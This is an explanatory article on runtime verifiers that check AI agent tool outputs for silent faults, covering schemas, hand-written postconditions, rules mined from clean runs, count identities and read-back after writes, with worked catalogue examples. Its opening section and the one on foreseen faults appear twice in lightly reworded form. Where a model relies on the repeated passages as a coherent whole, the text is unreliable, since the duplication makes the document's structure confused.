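# Runtime verifiers of agent tool outputs and the faults their specifications do not cover

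## What does a runtime verifier check, and what lies outside its specification?

A runtime verifier is a component that tests the outputs of an AI agent's tools while the agent is working. An AI agent here is a language model running in a loop. The model writes a request to a program or service, such as a search engine or a database. The code around the model, called the harness, runs the request and returns the reply, called the tool output, to the model as text. The model then makes another request or answers the user. Since the model usually has little other information to rely on, a wrong tool output tends to lead to a wrong answer.

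Many tool failures are easy to spot because the service times out or returns an error code, and the agent can try something else. Outputs that look correct but are wrong are harder to catch. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) opens with an example. An agent asks a catalogue service how many samples meet two conditions. Its documentation gives a slightly wrong name for one of the filters, so the service drops that filter and counts every sample that meets the other condition.

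Suppose the catalogue holds 400 samples, 150 of them come from tumours, and 60 of those 150 passed quality control. The user wants to know how many tumour samples passed, so the right answer is 60. The service ignores the quality filter and returns 150 with HTTP status 200, the code for success. Nothing about the reply looks odd, because 150 is a reasonable number of samples.

This is a silent fault, meaning one that yields a wrong output with no error message or failure status. *Tools Fail* (2024) was an early study of whether language models notice such errors. *RITE* (2026), a benchmark for shopping agents, adopts its working test from that paper: the output has a valid format, is wrong, and raises no exception. It excludes mistakes that arise only in the agent's own reasoning. Blame can be hard to assign. In the catalogue example, the documentation was wrong and the service did not reject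 unknown names. For this reason, *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse tool collection, treats silent failure as a property of the whole chain from agent to tool. A verifier can mostly ignore blame and test whether the output answers the request the agent sent.

Models are bad at catching faulty tool replies themselves. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) injected twelve kinds of fault into the tool replies of five agents. All five did worst on the silent data-quality faults, where the reply was stale, contradictory, off-topic or empty. Of the 40 scenarios with these faults, the best agent overall handled 29 and the weakest handled 13. Mazumder and Lia wrote the scenarios themselves, so the scores don't measure performance on ordinary traffic. Newer models have the same problem. When Dip and colleagues gave three GPT-5.6 models faulty counts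 in the style of the catalogue example, with no verifier in place, the models reported a wrong count in 59% to 89% of runs.

A runtime verifier tests an output against conditions declared in advance. Each condition is an obligation and has to be checkable, like "the reply contains a whole number" rather than "the reply is right". The full set of obligations is the specification. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), which describes a checker for an agent's finished work, also specifies for each condition the weakest kind of evidence that may settle it and whether a failure has to block acceptance. The evidence requirement matters for tool outputs too. In the catalogue example, no test of the reply alone can expose the fault, as Dip and colleagues point out, so the verifier has to send extra queries to the same service.

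Runtime verification comes from software engineering, where it means judging one execution of a program as it happens. *Bounded Loops* (2026) borrows the standard account, including its main restriction, that a monitor's verdict applies only to the run it observes. A catalogue count that passes today is little evidence that tomorrow's will pass. Some verifiers return a third verdict besides pass and fail. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) adds "unknown" for services where an update takes a while to become visible.

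A verifier's detection rate is the share of faulty outputs that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) report both rates in *Outcome Monitors* for a verifier whose obligations they derived from fault-free runs. On the harder tasks of the ToolMaze benchmark, it flagged 79.6% of silent faults and 1.39% of clean outputs. These rates are per tool output, so a task with ten clean tool calls would have about a 13% chance of at least one false alarm if false alarms were independent of each other.

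### The accepted set and the correct set

Among the possible outputs for a single request, C is the set of correct ones and A (for "accepted") is the set of those that satisfy every obligation. The user wants an output from C, and the verifier accepts any output in A.

A wrong output outside A violates some obligation, so the verifier flags it. That is an in-specification fault. A wrong output inside A satisfies everything on the list and goes straight through to the agent. That is an out-of-specification fault, and no amount of diligence in running the existing checks will find it. A correct output outside A causes a false alarm. In symbols:

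- detection rate = P(output outside A | output wrong)
- false-alarm rate = P(output outside A | output correct)

All this assumes that the verifier's code really tests what the obligations state, which isn't always so.

Suppose the specification in the catalogue example has only two obligations: the reply must be a whole number, and it must lie between 0 and 400. Then A contains 401 numbers, and only one of them, 60, is in C. The other 400 are wrong but acceptable, including 150, the number the service returned. The specification isn't false, but it is too weak to exclude them.

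*SpecAgent* (2026), a system that writes formal specifications for programs, faces the same gap. A correct condition on a program's result must admit every result the program actually produces, and a stronger condition admits fewer other results. Proving that the program meets the condition shows that the two are consistent, but not that the condition is strong enough, since a condition that admits every conceivable result would also pass. A specification for tool outputs must instead admit every correct answer. It can likewise be too loose without producing any signal, whereas false alarms show fairly quickly when it is too strict.

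Adding an obligation can only shrink A. So a longer specification never catches less than a shorter one, and it never raises fewer false alarms either. (When the verifier sends follow-up queries, A contains combinations of an output and the replies to those queries. The logic doesn't change.)

A verifier's detection rate is the probability that it catches a wrong output, so it depends as much on the faults that occur as on the verifier. The same specification can have a detection rate of 100% for a service with one kind of fault and 0% for a service with another. A detection rate therefore means little without a description of the faults it was measured on.

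### Violating an obligation and being foreseen

Whether a fault lies outside the specification doesn't depend on whether the specification's author foresaw it. A program can determine whether an output violates an obligation, but you would have to ask the author whether they foresaw that kind of error. An author may foresee an error and leave it out of the specification, or write an obligation that also catches errors they never considered.

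Suppose whoever wrote the catalogue's verifier worried that the service might ignore filters, and added a third obligation. The count with both filters, plus the count with the quality filter reversed, must equal the count with the tumour filter alone. When the service works, that gives 60 + 90 = 150. Suppose also that 240 of the catalogue's 400 samples passed quality control and 160 failed, and that 30 samples are labelled "tumour-adjacent", half of which passed. Now let the service go wrong in four ways.

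| What the service does | Count returned (right answer: 60) | Sum the verifier tests | Did the author foresee this class? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the quality filter | 150 | 150 + 150 = 150, false | Yes | Flagged |
| Loses part of the catalogue to a timeout during the first query | 45 | 45 + 90 = 150, false | No | Flagged |
| Ignores the tumour filter | 240 | 240 + 160 = 400, true | Yes | Passes |
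| Counts "tumour-adjacent" samples as tumours | 75 | 75 + 105 = 180, true | No | Passes |

The first row shows a fault that the verifier catches. A service that ignores the quality filter also ignores the reversed filter, so it returns the same 150 samples each time and the sum check fails.

In the second row, the verifier catches a timeout by luck, since its author never thought about timeouts. The numbers don't add up because the first query lost some records and the follow-up queries didn't. If all three queries had lost the same records, the numbers would have added up and the wrong count would have passed. Something similar happened when Dip and colleagues froze their own verifier, SilentGuard, and then wrote six new fault types. Its count check still fired on some of them.

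The check misses the error in the third row, even though the author had this class of error in mind. With the tumour filter gone, the three queries count all samples that passed, all samples that failed, and the entire catalogue. The first two counts still sum to the third. The check is sound for the filter it covers, but it covers only one of the two. Dip and colleagues avoid this by repeating the test for every condition in the request.

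Partial checks of this kind seem to be normal. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) compares the checks that programs make around their calls to language models with those they ought to make. It found gaps in 63% of the expected constraints. In 39% a check existed but covered only part of what it should, and in 15% the constraint was missing. One example is SWE-agent, a coding agent that enforces a rule of one action per reply only when the reply arrives as a function call. These checks are around models, not tools, so the percentages won't transfer exactly, but I see no reason for programmers to be more thorough with one than the other.

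## What does a runtime verifier check, and what lies outside its specification?

A runtime verifier is a component that tests the outputs of an AI agent's tools while the agent is working. An AI agent here is a language model running in a loop. The model writes a request to a program or service, such as a search engine or a database. The surrounding code, called the harness, runs the request and gives the model the reply, or tool output, as text. The model then makes another request or answers the user. Because the model usually has little other information, a wrong tool output tends to lead to a wrong answer.

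Many tool failures are easy to spot because the service times out or returns an error code, and the agent can then try something else. Wrong outputs that look correct are harder to spot. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) opens with an example in which an agent asks a catalogue service how many samples meet two conditions. The service's documentation gives a slightly wrong name for one of the filters, so the service drops that filter and counts every sample that meets the other condition.

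Suppose the catalogue holds 400 samples, 150 of them come from tumours, and 60 of those passed quality control. The user wants to know how many tumour samples passed, so the right answer is 60. The service ignores the quality filter and returns 150, with HTTP status 200, the code for success. The reply doesn't look odd, because 150 is a plausible number of samples.

This is a silent fault, one that produces a wrong output with no error message or failure status. *Tools Fail* (2024) was an early study of whether language models notice such errors. *RITE* (2026), a benchmark for e-commerce agents, adopts that paper's test for a silent fault (the output has a valid format, is wrong, and raises no exception) and excludes mistakes that arise only in the agent's reasoning. It can be hard to tell which component is at fault. In the catalogue example, the documentation was wrong, but the service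 also didn't reject names it didn't recognize. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a tool collection called ToolUniverse, treats silent failure as a property of the whole chain from agent to tool. A verifier can mostly ignore which component is at fault and test whether the output answers the request the agent sent.

Checking is left to a verifier because models are bad at doing it themselves. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) injected twelve kinds of fault into the tool replies of five agents. All five did worst on the silent data-quality faults, where the reply was stale, contradictory, off-topic or empty. The best agent overall handled 29 of those 40 scenarios and the weakest handled 13. Mazumder and Lia wrote the scenarios themselves, so the scores don't measure performance on ordinary traffic. Newer models have the same problem. When Dip and colleagues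 gave three GPT-5.6 models silently wrong counts, with no verifier in place, the models reported a wrong count in 59% to 89% of runs.

A runtime verifier tests the output against conditions declared in advance. Each condition is an obligation and must be checkable, such as "the reply contains a whole number" rather than "the reply is right". Together, the obligations form the specification. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), which describes a checker for an agent's finished work, also specifies for each obligation the weakest kind of evidence that may settle it and whether a failure must block acceptance. The evidence requirement matters for tool outputs too. In the catalogue example, as Dip and colleagues point out, no test of the reply alone can expose the fault, so the verifier has to send extra queries to the same service.

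Runtime verification comes from software engineering, where it means judging one execution of a program as it happens. *Bounded Loops* (2026) borrows the standard account and keeps its main restriction, that a monitor's verdict applies only to the run it observes. A catalogue count that passes today is little evidence that tomorrow's will pass. Some verifiers return a third verdict besides pass and fail. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) adds "unknown" for services where an update takes a while to become visible.

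A verifier's detection rate is the share of faulty outputs it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs it flags. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, report both for a verifier whose obligations they derived from fault-free runs. On the harder tasks of the ToolMaze benchmark, it flagged 79.6% of silent faults and 1.39% of clean outputs. These rates are per tool output, not per task. If false alarms were independent, a task with ten clean tool calls would have about a 13% chance of at least one false alarm.

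### The accepted set and the correct set

Of all the outputs that a single request could return, C is the set of correct ones and A, for accepted, is the set that satisfies every obligation. The user wants an output from C, and the verifier lets through any output in A.

A wrong output outside A violates some obligation, so the verifier flags it. That is an in-specification fault. A wrong output inside A satisfies everything on the list and goes straight through to the agent. That is an out-of-specification fault, and no amount of diligence in running the existing checks will find it. A correct output outside A causes a false alarm. In symbols:

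- detection rate = P(output outside A | output wrong)
- false-alarm rate = P(output outside A | output correct)

All this assumes that the verifier's code really tests what the obligations state, which isn't always so.

Suppose the specification in the catalogue example has only two obligations: the reply must be a whole number, and it must lie between 0 and 400. Then A contains 401 numbers, and C contains only one of them, 60. The verifier accepts the other 400 even though they are all wrong, including 150, the number the service returned. Both obligations hold for every correct answer, but they are too weak to exclude these wrong ones.

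*SpecAgent* (2026), a system that writes formal specifications for programs, faces the same gap. A correct condition on a program's result must allow every result the program actually produces, and a stronger condition allows fewer others. Proving that the program meets the condition shows only that the two are consistent, so a condition that allowed every conceivable result would also pass. A specification for tool outputs must instead allow every correct answer, but the asymmetry is similar. False alarms fairly quickly expose a specification that is too strict, while one that is too loose produces no signal.

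Adding an obligation can only shrink A. So a longer specification never catches less than the shorter one it extends, and it never raises fewer false alarms either. (When the verifier sends follow-up queries, A contains combinations of an output and the replies to those queries. The logic doesn't change.)

A verifier's detection rate is the probability that it catches a wrong output, so it depends on which faults occur as much as on the verifier. The same specification can detect 100% of the wrong outputs from a service with one kind of fault and 0% from a service with another. A detection rate therefore means little without a description of the faults it was measured on.

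### Violating an obligation and being foreseen

A fault lies outside the specification when the output violates none of the specified obligations, whether or not the author foresaw that class of error. A program can determine whether an output violates an obligation, but finding out what the author foresaw requires asking the author or reading the author's notes.

Suppose whoever wrote the catalogue's verifier was worried about ignored filters and added a third obligation. The count with both filters, plus the count with the quality filter reversed, must equal the count with the tumour filter alone. When the service works, that gives 60 + 90 = 150. Suppose also that 240 of the 400 samples passed quality control and 160 failed, and that 30 samples are labelled "tumour-adjacent", half of which passed. Now consider four ways the service could go wrong.

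| What the service does | Count returned (right answer: 60) | Sum the verifier tests | Did the author foresee this class? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the quality filter | 150 | 150 + 150 = 150, false | Yes | Flagged |
| Loses part of the catalogue to a timeout during the first query | 45 | 45 + 90 = 150, false | No | Flagged |
| Ignores the tumour filter | 240 | 240 + 160 = 400, true | Yes | Passes |
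| Counts "tumour-adjacent" samples as tumours | 75 | 75 + 105 = 180, true | No | Passes |

The author wrote the sum check with an ignored quality filter in mind. A service that ignores this filter also ignores the reversed version, so it returns the same 150 samples each time and the check fails.

The verifier catches this timeout by luck, since the author never thought about timeouts. The sum fails because the first query lost some records and the follow-up queries didn't. If all three queries had lost the same records, the numbers would have added up and the wrong count would have passed. Dip and colleagues saw similar luck with their own verifier, SilentGuard. They wrote six new fault types after freezing it, and its count check still flagged some of them.

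The check misses an ignored tumour filter, even though the author expected ignored filters. Without that filter, the three queries count all samples that passed, all samples that failed, and the entire catalogue, so the numbers still add up. The check is sound but covers only one of the two filters. Dip and colleagues avoid this by repeating the test for every condition in the request.

Partial checks of this kind seem to be normal. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) compares the checks that programs make around their calls to language models with the checks they ought to make. Of the expected constraints, 63% had some gap, including 39% that were only partly checked and 15% that were missing altogether. For example, the coding agent SWE-agent enforces a rule of one action per reply only for function calls. These percentages may not hold for checks around tools, though programmers are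 probably not much more thorough with one kind of check than the other.

An author can also foresee an error and have no check for it. Dip and colleagues include a service that matches the beginnings of words among their fault types, knowing that their count check cannot detect it. The "tumour-adjacent" row shows the same error when the author did not foresee it. All three queries contain the same error, so the sum is still correct and the check passes whether or not the author foresaw the problem.

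A detection rate on "unanticipated" errors combines errors the verifier can catch by luck, such as the timeout, with errors it cannot catch, such as the label match. The rate therefore depends on the proportion of each in the test.

### How common silent faults are

Dip and colleagues tested whether real services ignore misnamed filters. They queried 15 public research APIs (an API is the interface through which other programs query a service), including those of the protein database UniProtKB and the chemistry database ChEMBL. They sent each API one query with no filter, one with the filter as documented, and two or three with a plausible wrong name for the filter. If a query with a misnamed filter returns a success status and exactly the unfiltered count, the service has ignored the filter.

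Ten of the 15 APIs did this for at least one wrong name. The worst case was ChEMBL, which returned 2,921,148, about 691 times the correct count of 4,225. A careful reader might catch an error that large, but five of the ten were off by a factor of about four or less, which is harder to notice and so more worrying. For example, the wildlife site iNaturalist returned 18,185 instead of 11,212, and neither number looks more plausible than the other. The remaining five APIs rejected the unknown name with an error, which is what a caller would want.

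Two other mistakes also caused silent faults. When the researchers requested more records per page than the service allows, 6 of the 14 APIs they could test returned fewer records without an error. Three APIs ignored a filter when its value contained a typo, such as an invalid date. Altogether, 11 of the 15 APIs showed at least one silent fault.

That figure counts services rather than calls, so it shows that most of these services can fail silently after a mistake in the request, but not how often agents make such mistakes. On nine of the APIs, seven open-weight models with no verifier answered 92.1% of count questions correctly when they had the right documentation. After the researchers changed one filter name in the documentation, the same models gave a wrong count 89.8% of the time. The real-world error rate therefore depends heavily on how good the documentation is. The fifteen research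 databases are also not a random sample of the services agents call.

In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested commercial services and found much the same behaviour. On one people-search service, a query for vice presidents at companies of a certain size returned 28,417 people when the size range was written as "51,200". When the range was written as "51-200", the query returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size filter.

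They mainly asked what predicts a silent failure. For each parameter, they compared a call without it, a call with a valid value, and a call with an altered value that a language model might plausibly write, such as a synonym or a different separator. If the altered call gave the same result as the call without the parameter, the server had discarded the value. They scored 219 altered calls across 27 vendors and set aside those where the server interpreted the altered value correctly. Silent failures occurred in 0 of 111 calls where the API's machine-readable description stated the permitted values, and in 44 of 61 where only a sentence for human readers stated them.

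The contrast reflects the vendors' behavior less than it appears to, because every call went through Monid, an intermediary that validates requests against the machine-readable description. Monid rejected 110 of those 111 calls before they reached a vendor. The result therefore mostly shows that a validator enforces the rules it has in machine-readable form and lets everything else through. The requests it lets through are its accepted set. Machine-readable rules are scarce in public API descriptions: across 2,501 of them, Li and colleagues found that only 15.2% of the 721,320 parameters had any machine-checkable constraint.

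These numbers have other limitations, though none would reverse the finding. The live tests covered only read-only calls that cost two cents or less, and the authors disclose ties to the company behind Monid. They excluded 42 parameters that had no visible effect, some of which may also have been silent faults. The paper's breakdown by vendor adds up to 64 silent failures, not 44, perhaps because it includes calls that the authors later excluded.

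Li and colleagues also describe an error in the models' requests rather than in the tool. When the task was to find certified pre-owned cars, models asked the service for "used" cars in all 23 attempts, and the service returned used cars. A verifier given only the request, and not the user's task, cannot detect this error because the output was correct for that request.

Panthi and Abdelfattah come closest to measuring ordinary traffic. They ran their verifier over 53,078 recorded replies from 427 public tools, without injecting any faults, and it flagged 0.80% of them. The base rate of silent faults could be lower, because they didn't confirm every flag as a real failure, or much higher, because the verifier misses faults that its obligations don't cover.

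Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, gives a view from inside one running system, a personal-assistant agent with about 40 scheduled jobs. Over eight weeks Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automated indicator stayed green. Wu sorts them by mechanism:

- In eight, an operational step never happened, or a diagnostic tool was itself broken. One job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule.
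- In five, some layer of the software swallowed the error or stripped out its cause.
- In four, the code rested on an assumption that production violated.
- In four, fabricated or unfounded content reached the user as if it were genuine. In one of these an error message ended up among the input data, and the language model turned it into a report on a "Hugging Face platform crisis".
- One came from a quirk of the operating environment.

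The failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days, and in roughly 70% of cases a person reading the output noticed first. Many of these incidents don't involve a tool output, so the list covers more than a runtime verifier could handle. The incidents also all come from one system on one machine, and Wu and an AI collaborator sorted them without independent annotators.

Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the system's declared checks, as they stood beforehand, could have caught them. The checks would have fully caught none and given a partial warning for two. The zero was nearly guaranteed, since an incident was listed only if the checks had kept passing. The reasons for the misses are more informative, because in 12 of the 15 the failure lay in a dimension that no check had covered.

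For months, 67 of the same system's 827 checks ran an empty piece of code because the program read their instructions from the wrong field. These checks passed everything, even though the people who wrote them knew what to look for. Wu found out only when a new check failed to flag a deliberate violation.

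## How are obligations obtained and tested while the agent runs?

Some obligations need only a service's published documentation. Others need a person who knows the task, a set of past runs, extra queries while the agent waits, or a check of the records the tool should have changed. An obligation's source largely determines which errors it can detect and what causes false alarms.

### Schemas and types

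A schema is a machine-readable description of a request or a reply. It lists the fields, the type of each value and usually which fields are required. A verifier can test a request against the schema before sending it and test the reply when it arrives, without making an extra query.

SilentGuard, the verifier built by Dip and colleagues, checks requests and rejects any parameter that isn't on the service's published list. This stops the misnamed filter in the catalogue example before the service can ignore it. On the nine public APIs, one changed filter name led unguarded models to a wrong count in 89.8% of runs. This check alone reduced the figure to 21.0%, and the full verifier did no better (21.3%).

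Most of the remaining errors came from services such as UniProtKB and arXiv, which take their filters as text inside a single query string. A check on parameter names doesn't catch mistakes in those filters. It also misses bad values for valid parameters. When the researchers gave agents documentation with the wrong date format for iNaturalist, which silently ignores such dates, every answer was wrong despite the check.

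To check replies, Panthi and Abdelfattah derived obligations for AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps, from the apps' public schemas. Their verifier checks each reply, including its nested parts, and flags a missing compulsory field or a value of the wrong type. It raised no flags in 38 clean episodes of their development sample, but an earlier schema-only check on the ToolMaze benchmark flagged 18% of clean outputs. False alarms arise when the schema doesn't match what the service normally returns, for instance when it marks an optional field as compulsory.

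A schema can express "this should be a number" but not "this should be 60", so the wrong count in the catalogue example passes.

### Hand-written postconditions

To exclude more wrong outputs, someone has to write down what a particular tool should return. This idea dates back at least to Hoare logic (1969), which describes a piece of a program by a precondition that must hold before it runs and a postcondition that must hold afterwards. Bertrand Meyer's design by contract turned this into a practical method in which programmers specify what each component requires from its caller and what it guarantees in return.

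Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, apply the same scheme to agents. Their system keeps a store of trusted facts, each with a name, a value and a type. Every tool has a precondition that tests the store and a postcondition that tests the store together with the tool's result. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. The system fills the store with facts from the user's request, such as "location: New York".
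2. The model reads the request, the conversation and a summary of the store. It either answers or describes the tool it needs.
3. The system retrieves tools that fit the description and ranks them.
4. It goes down the list, skipping any tool whose precondition fails and any tool that has already failed during this task.
5. It generates the arguments for the next eligible tool and runs it.
6. It tests the postcondition. If the result passes, the system adds it to the store and returns to step 2. Otherwise it discards the result, marks the tool as failed and tries the next one.
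7. If no tool on the list passes, the task ends in failure. It also ends after a fixed number of rounds.

The system tests a tool's postcondition after the tool has run. This is harmless for a weather lookup, but if the tool makes a payment, discarding the reply doesn't undo it, and the next tool on the list may make the payment again. A tool marked as failed also stays off the list for the rest of the task, so a single false alarm can remove a tool that works.

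One worked example in the paper looks like such a false alarm. The user asks about the weather in New York. The first tool returns 72 degrees and sunny, but its postcondition also requires a humidity value, so the system rejects the reply. A second tool returns 72 degrees, sunny and 65% humidity, which passes. The first reply was probably correct and would have answered the question. The postcondition accepts any number as the temperature, so a reply of 27 degrees with a humidity value would have passed.

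Postconditions can be much stronger than that. For a tool that lists the files in a directory, Liu and colleagues require the result to equal the listing already in the store for that directory. This excludes every wrong answer, but only because the verifier already has the right one, so the agent hardly needs the tool. Useful postconditions mostly fall between these two in strength.

On MCP-Universe, a benchmark that connects agents to live tool servers, postconditions rejected 11.8% of tool calls. More than half of those rejections (6.3% of calls) were for empty results. Liu and colleagues count these as silent failures, but an empty list is correct when nothing matches the search, so a blanket rule against empty results will reject some correct outputs. The rejection figures don't separate correct empty results from failures.

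The rejections seem to have helped more than they hurt. With GPT-5.2, the average success rate across three groups of MCP-Universe tasks was 57.0% with the full system and 46.2% without the postcondition check. The success rate counts completed tasks, so it doesn't measure how many wrong outputs the postconditions caught.

The main burden is labour, because each API needs its own contract and ToolBench, the other benchmark in the paper, contains more than 16,000 APIs. *Rules to Tools* (Ning, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the effort, although its checks test scientific programs that an agent is repairing, not tool outputs. The researchers started with 21 draft checks for seven tasks and kept 14 after review and trial runs. Those 14 raised no false alarms in 36 evaluations of accepted programs and caught all seven faults that the researchers had planted, but only one of the seven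 programs that had really failed triggered a check.

### Rules mined from clean runs

Writing obligations by hand is slow, so another approach is to infer them from runs in which nothing went wrong. Daikon, a tool for ordinary software, monitors a program as it runs and reports properties that held every time, called likely invariants. Panthi and Abdelfattah do the same with tool outputs. They divide the clean ToolMaze workflows into five groups and test each group with rules mined from the other four, so no rule is tested on a run it came from.

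A rule must hold in every clean sample and most rules also need a minimum number of samples:

| Rule | Condition for accepting it | Output that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Required field | The field appears in every clean result; no minimum number | The display currency is missing |
| Type | The value has one of the types seen in clean results | An exchange rate has an unfamiliar type |
| Echoed argument | The field occurs in at least 2 pairs of request and result, and matches the request each time | The flight number differs from the one requested |
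| Positive value | A required field is a number in at least 3 samples and always above zero | A price is negative |
| Category | A required field has a name on a list of category-like names, with at least 4 text samples and at most 8 distinct values | A currency that never occurred before |
| Linear relation | Two required fields fit one straight line in at least 4 samples with at least 3 distinct values | A cart's subtotal doesn't fit its item count |
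| Date order | One of three fixed pairs of dates occurs in at least 2 samples, and the first date is never later than the second | An end date falls before its start date |

For the linear relation, the miner looks for constants α and β such that g = αf + β holds for fields f and g to within 10⁻⁸ in every sample. While the agent runs, the verifier allows a looser tolerance of 10⁻⁵.

Mining the five ToolMaze rule sets, which contain 15,041 rules from 400 workflows, took under two seconds and required no calls to a language model. Checking a reply against the rules needs no further queries.

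False alarms come mainly from coincidences in a small sample. The cart rule in the table, which fired in the experiments, makes the subtotal a linear function of the item count. That is true only if every item costs the same, so the relation was probably an accident of the carts in the clean runs. By contrast, one of the rules that Panthi and Abdelfattah mined from the order database of a retail benchmark has an obvious reason behind it. It states that the net payment equals the item total for any order that nobody cancelled. The miner can't distinguish between these two kinds of rule, and it would also learn any error that occurred consistently in the "clean" runs.

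SilentGuard uses the same mining method. If a rule has held in n clean samples and never failed, Dip and colleagues estimate a 1/(n + 2) chance that it will fail on the next correct output. That chance is 25% for a rule with 2 samples and 17% for a rule with 4, and it would take 98 samples to reduce it to 1%. These estimates are probably too high, since all of Panthi and Abdelfattah's rules together flagged only 1.39% of clean outputs, but they show how little evidence the minimums require.

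Outside a benchmark, on recorded replies from 427 public tools, the mined rules behaved mostly like a schema inferred from the clean samples. Of the 590 flags, 62% were for a field that had not appeared in those samples, and missing fields, error fields and unfamiliar types brought the total to about 96%. The other 4% came from rules about categories, echoed arguments, positive values and linear relations.

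Mined rules compare fields within one reply, or a reply with its request. They can catch a negative price or a reply about the wrong flight, but they can do very little to catch a wrong number that looks plausible on its own. When Dip and colleagues tested the rules on wrong counts that raised no error, the rules flagged 3.5% of the faulted runs and 6.2% of the clean ones.

### Relations between several queries

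A verifier that doesn't have the right answer may still be able to check whether several answers fit together as they should. Software testers call the expected relationship between the answers a metamorphic relation, and T. Y. Chen and colleagues introduced the technique in 1998. Rigger and Su later used a version of it to find bugs in database engines, by splitting a query into parts and comparing the combined results with the result of the whole query. Testers normally run such checks before the software goes into use, but SilentGuard runs them on each call the agent makes.

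Its main check is the count identity, which is the sum check from the catalogue example. Take a catalogue with 120 human samples, of which 30 are liver samples and 90 are not. When N stands for the count that the service returns,

N(human and liver) + N(human and not liver) = N(human)

gives 30 + 90 = 120 when the service works correctly.

Ignored filters aren't the only faults that break the identity. Say the catalogue has 400 samples in all, including 20 liver samples that aren't human. Dip and colleagues injected faults of each of the following kinds:

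| What the service does | Human and liver | Human and not liver | Sum | Human | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | 30 | 90 | 120 | 120 | Holds |
| Ignores the liver filter | 120 | 120 | 240 | 120 | Fails |
| Joins conditions with OR instead of AND | 140 | 380 | 520 | 120 | Fails |
| Never reports more than 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | Fails |
| Adds one to every count | 31 | 91 | 122 | 121 | Fails |
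| Reads "not liver" as "liver" | 30 | 30 | 60 | 120 | Fails |

The last row is a false alarm, because the service answered the agent's query correctly and only the verifier's follow-up query went wrong. Dip and colleagues count such runs as faulty, so their figures for clean runs exclude these alarms.

The identity also assumes that every field has two possible states, so that a sample either is or isn't a liver sample. Many databases leave samples with no recorded tissue out of both groups. If 10 of the 120 human samples have no recorded tissue, the sum is 30 + 80 = 110, and the check fails even though the count of 30 is right. Rigger and Su's method adds a third query for the missing values, which restores the total of 120, but SilentGuard doesn't.

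The other assumption is that the total doesn't change between queries. If somebody adds a human sample after the first two queries, the verifier compares 120 with 121 and raises a false alarm. Services that only estimate their totals also cause false alarms.

Dip and colleagues call the check exact and set its false-alarm risk to zero, because a correct count always passes on a service that meets the assumptions. This doesn't show that real services meet them. The identity held on all 25 live queries they tried and on 49 correct answers they replayed. Even if those two sets don't overlap, the formula for mined rules would give a false-alarm risk of 1/76, or 1.3%, slightly above SilentGuard's 1% threshold for letting a rule block an output.

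SilentGuard makes two extra queries for each condition in the request, so a request with three conditions needs six. These queries add time and count toward any quota the service imposes, although SilentGuard was still faster per faulty run than asking a second language model to judge the result (18.9 seconds against 47.2). The service must also support "not" in queries, which many services don't.

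A simpler relation works without it. The verifier repeats the query with a different value for the filter, and if the count stays the same, it concludes that the service ignored the filter. This value swap caught 26 of the 28 misnamed filters that real APIs had ignored. It can raise a false alarm when two values match the same number of records. Changing totals cause false alarms for the count identity, but here they cause missed faults. In the iNaturalist test, four wrong answers passed because the live total had moved slightly between the two queries, which made the ignored filter look as if it worked.

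When the reply is a list of records, the verifier can test each record against the filter, check for duplicates and compare the length of the list with the reported total. This needs no extra query if the records include the field being filtered on.

Dip and colleagues went through the documentation of 84 operations in 13 public APIs to see which of these checks would be possible. The record check was possible for 47 operations, the value swap for 56 and the count identity for 25. At least one exact check was possible for 61. Searches allowed an exact check most often. Only 5 of the 16 operations that fetch a single record by its ID allowed one, because there is little to compare the record with.

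These relations can express that a service processed a request inconsistently, but not an error that all the queries share.

### Reading the state back after a write

Everything so far concerns tools that look up information. When a tool changes something, its reply only reports the change, and the verifier can read the service's records to check the reply.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* describes a wrapper that checks the postconditions of tool calls. One of the paper's test tasks is to record an invoice. The postcondition requires that the invoice's row exist and contain the right invoice number and amount. Checking only that the row exists would miss a partial write, in which the service creates the row but leaves the amount blank.

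The wrapper's main purpose is to prevent duplicate actions. A request to send a welcome message may succeed on the server, but the confirmation may get lost and the request time out. An agent that treats the timeout as a failure will send the message again. The wrapper instead waits, reads the state and repeats the action only if the read shows that it didn't happen. Each attempt carries the same idempotency key, a label computed from the action's details, so that a server that supports such keys can ignore a repeat.

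In a simulation with frequent faults, this reduced the share of runs with duplicate actions from 72% to 20% on a customer-activation task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task. Each figure comes from 25 runs, and the researchers designed the postconditions for their own simulator.

The wrapper has a large gap for silent faults because it reads the state back only after an ambiguous reply, such as a timeout, and accepts any reply that reports success. But a service can report success after completing only part of the work, which is one of the four failure types the paper sets out to handle. To catch that, a verifier would have to read the state back after every write. Dip and colleagues list such a check among their exact checks but didn't test it.

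A read-back requires one extra read per write, sometimes a wait, and a postcondition for each task. It can detect a lost, incomplete or incorrect write, as long as the postcondition covers the part that went wrong. For example, the activation task calls for exactly one welcome message, but its stated postcondition covers only the customer's status and activation time, so a run that sent two messages would still satisfy it.

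A verifier raises false alarms when it reads the record too early or after another user has legitimately changed it. Early reads are common enough to affect what verdicts a verifier should give.

### Satisfied, violated or unknown

Many services keep several copies of their data and update them one after another (eventual consistency), so a read just after a write may reach a copy that hasn't changed yet.

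Suppose the copies need up to two seconds to agree, and the verifier looks for the welcome message after half a second and finds nothing. If the verdict is "violated", the agent sends a second message, and if it is "satisfied", a message that failed never goes out. The read doesn't justify either verdict, so the verifier needs a third, "unknown", on which it waits and reads again.

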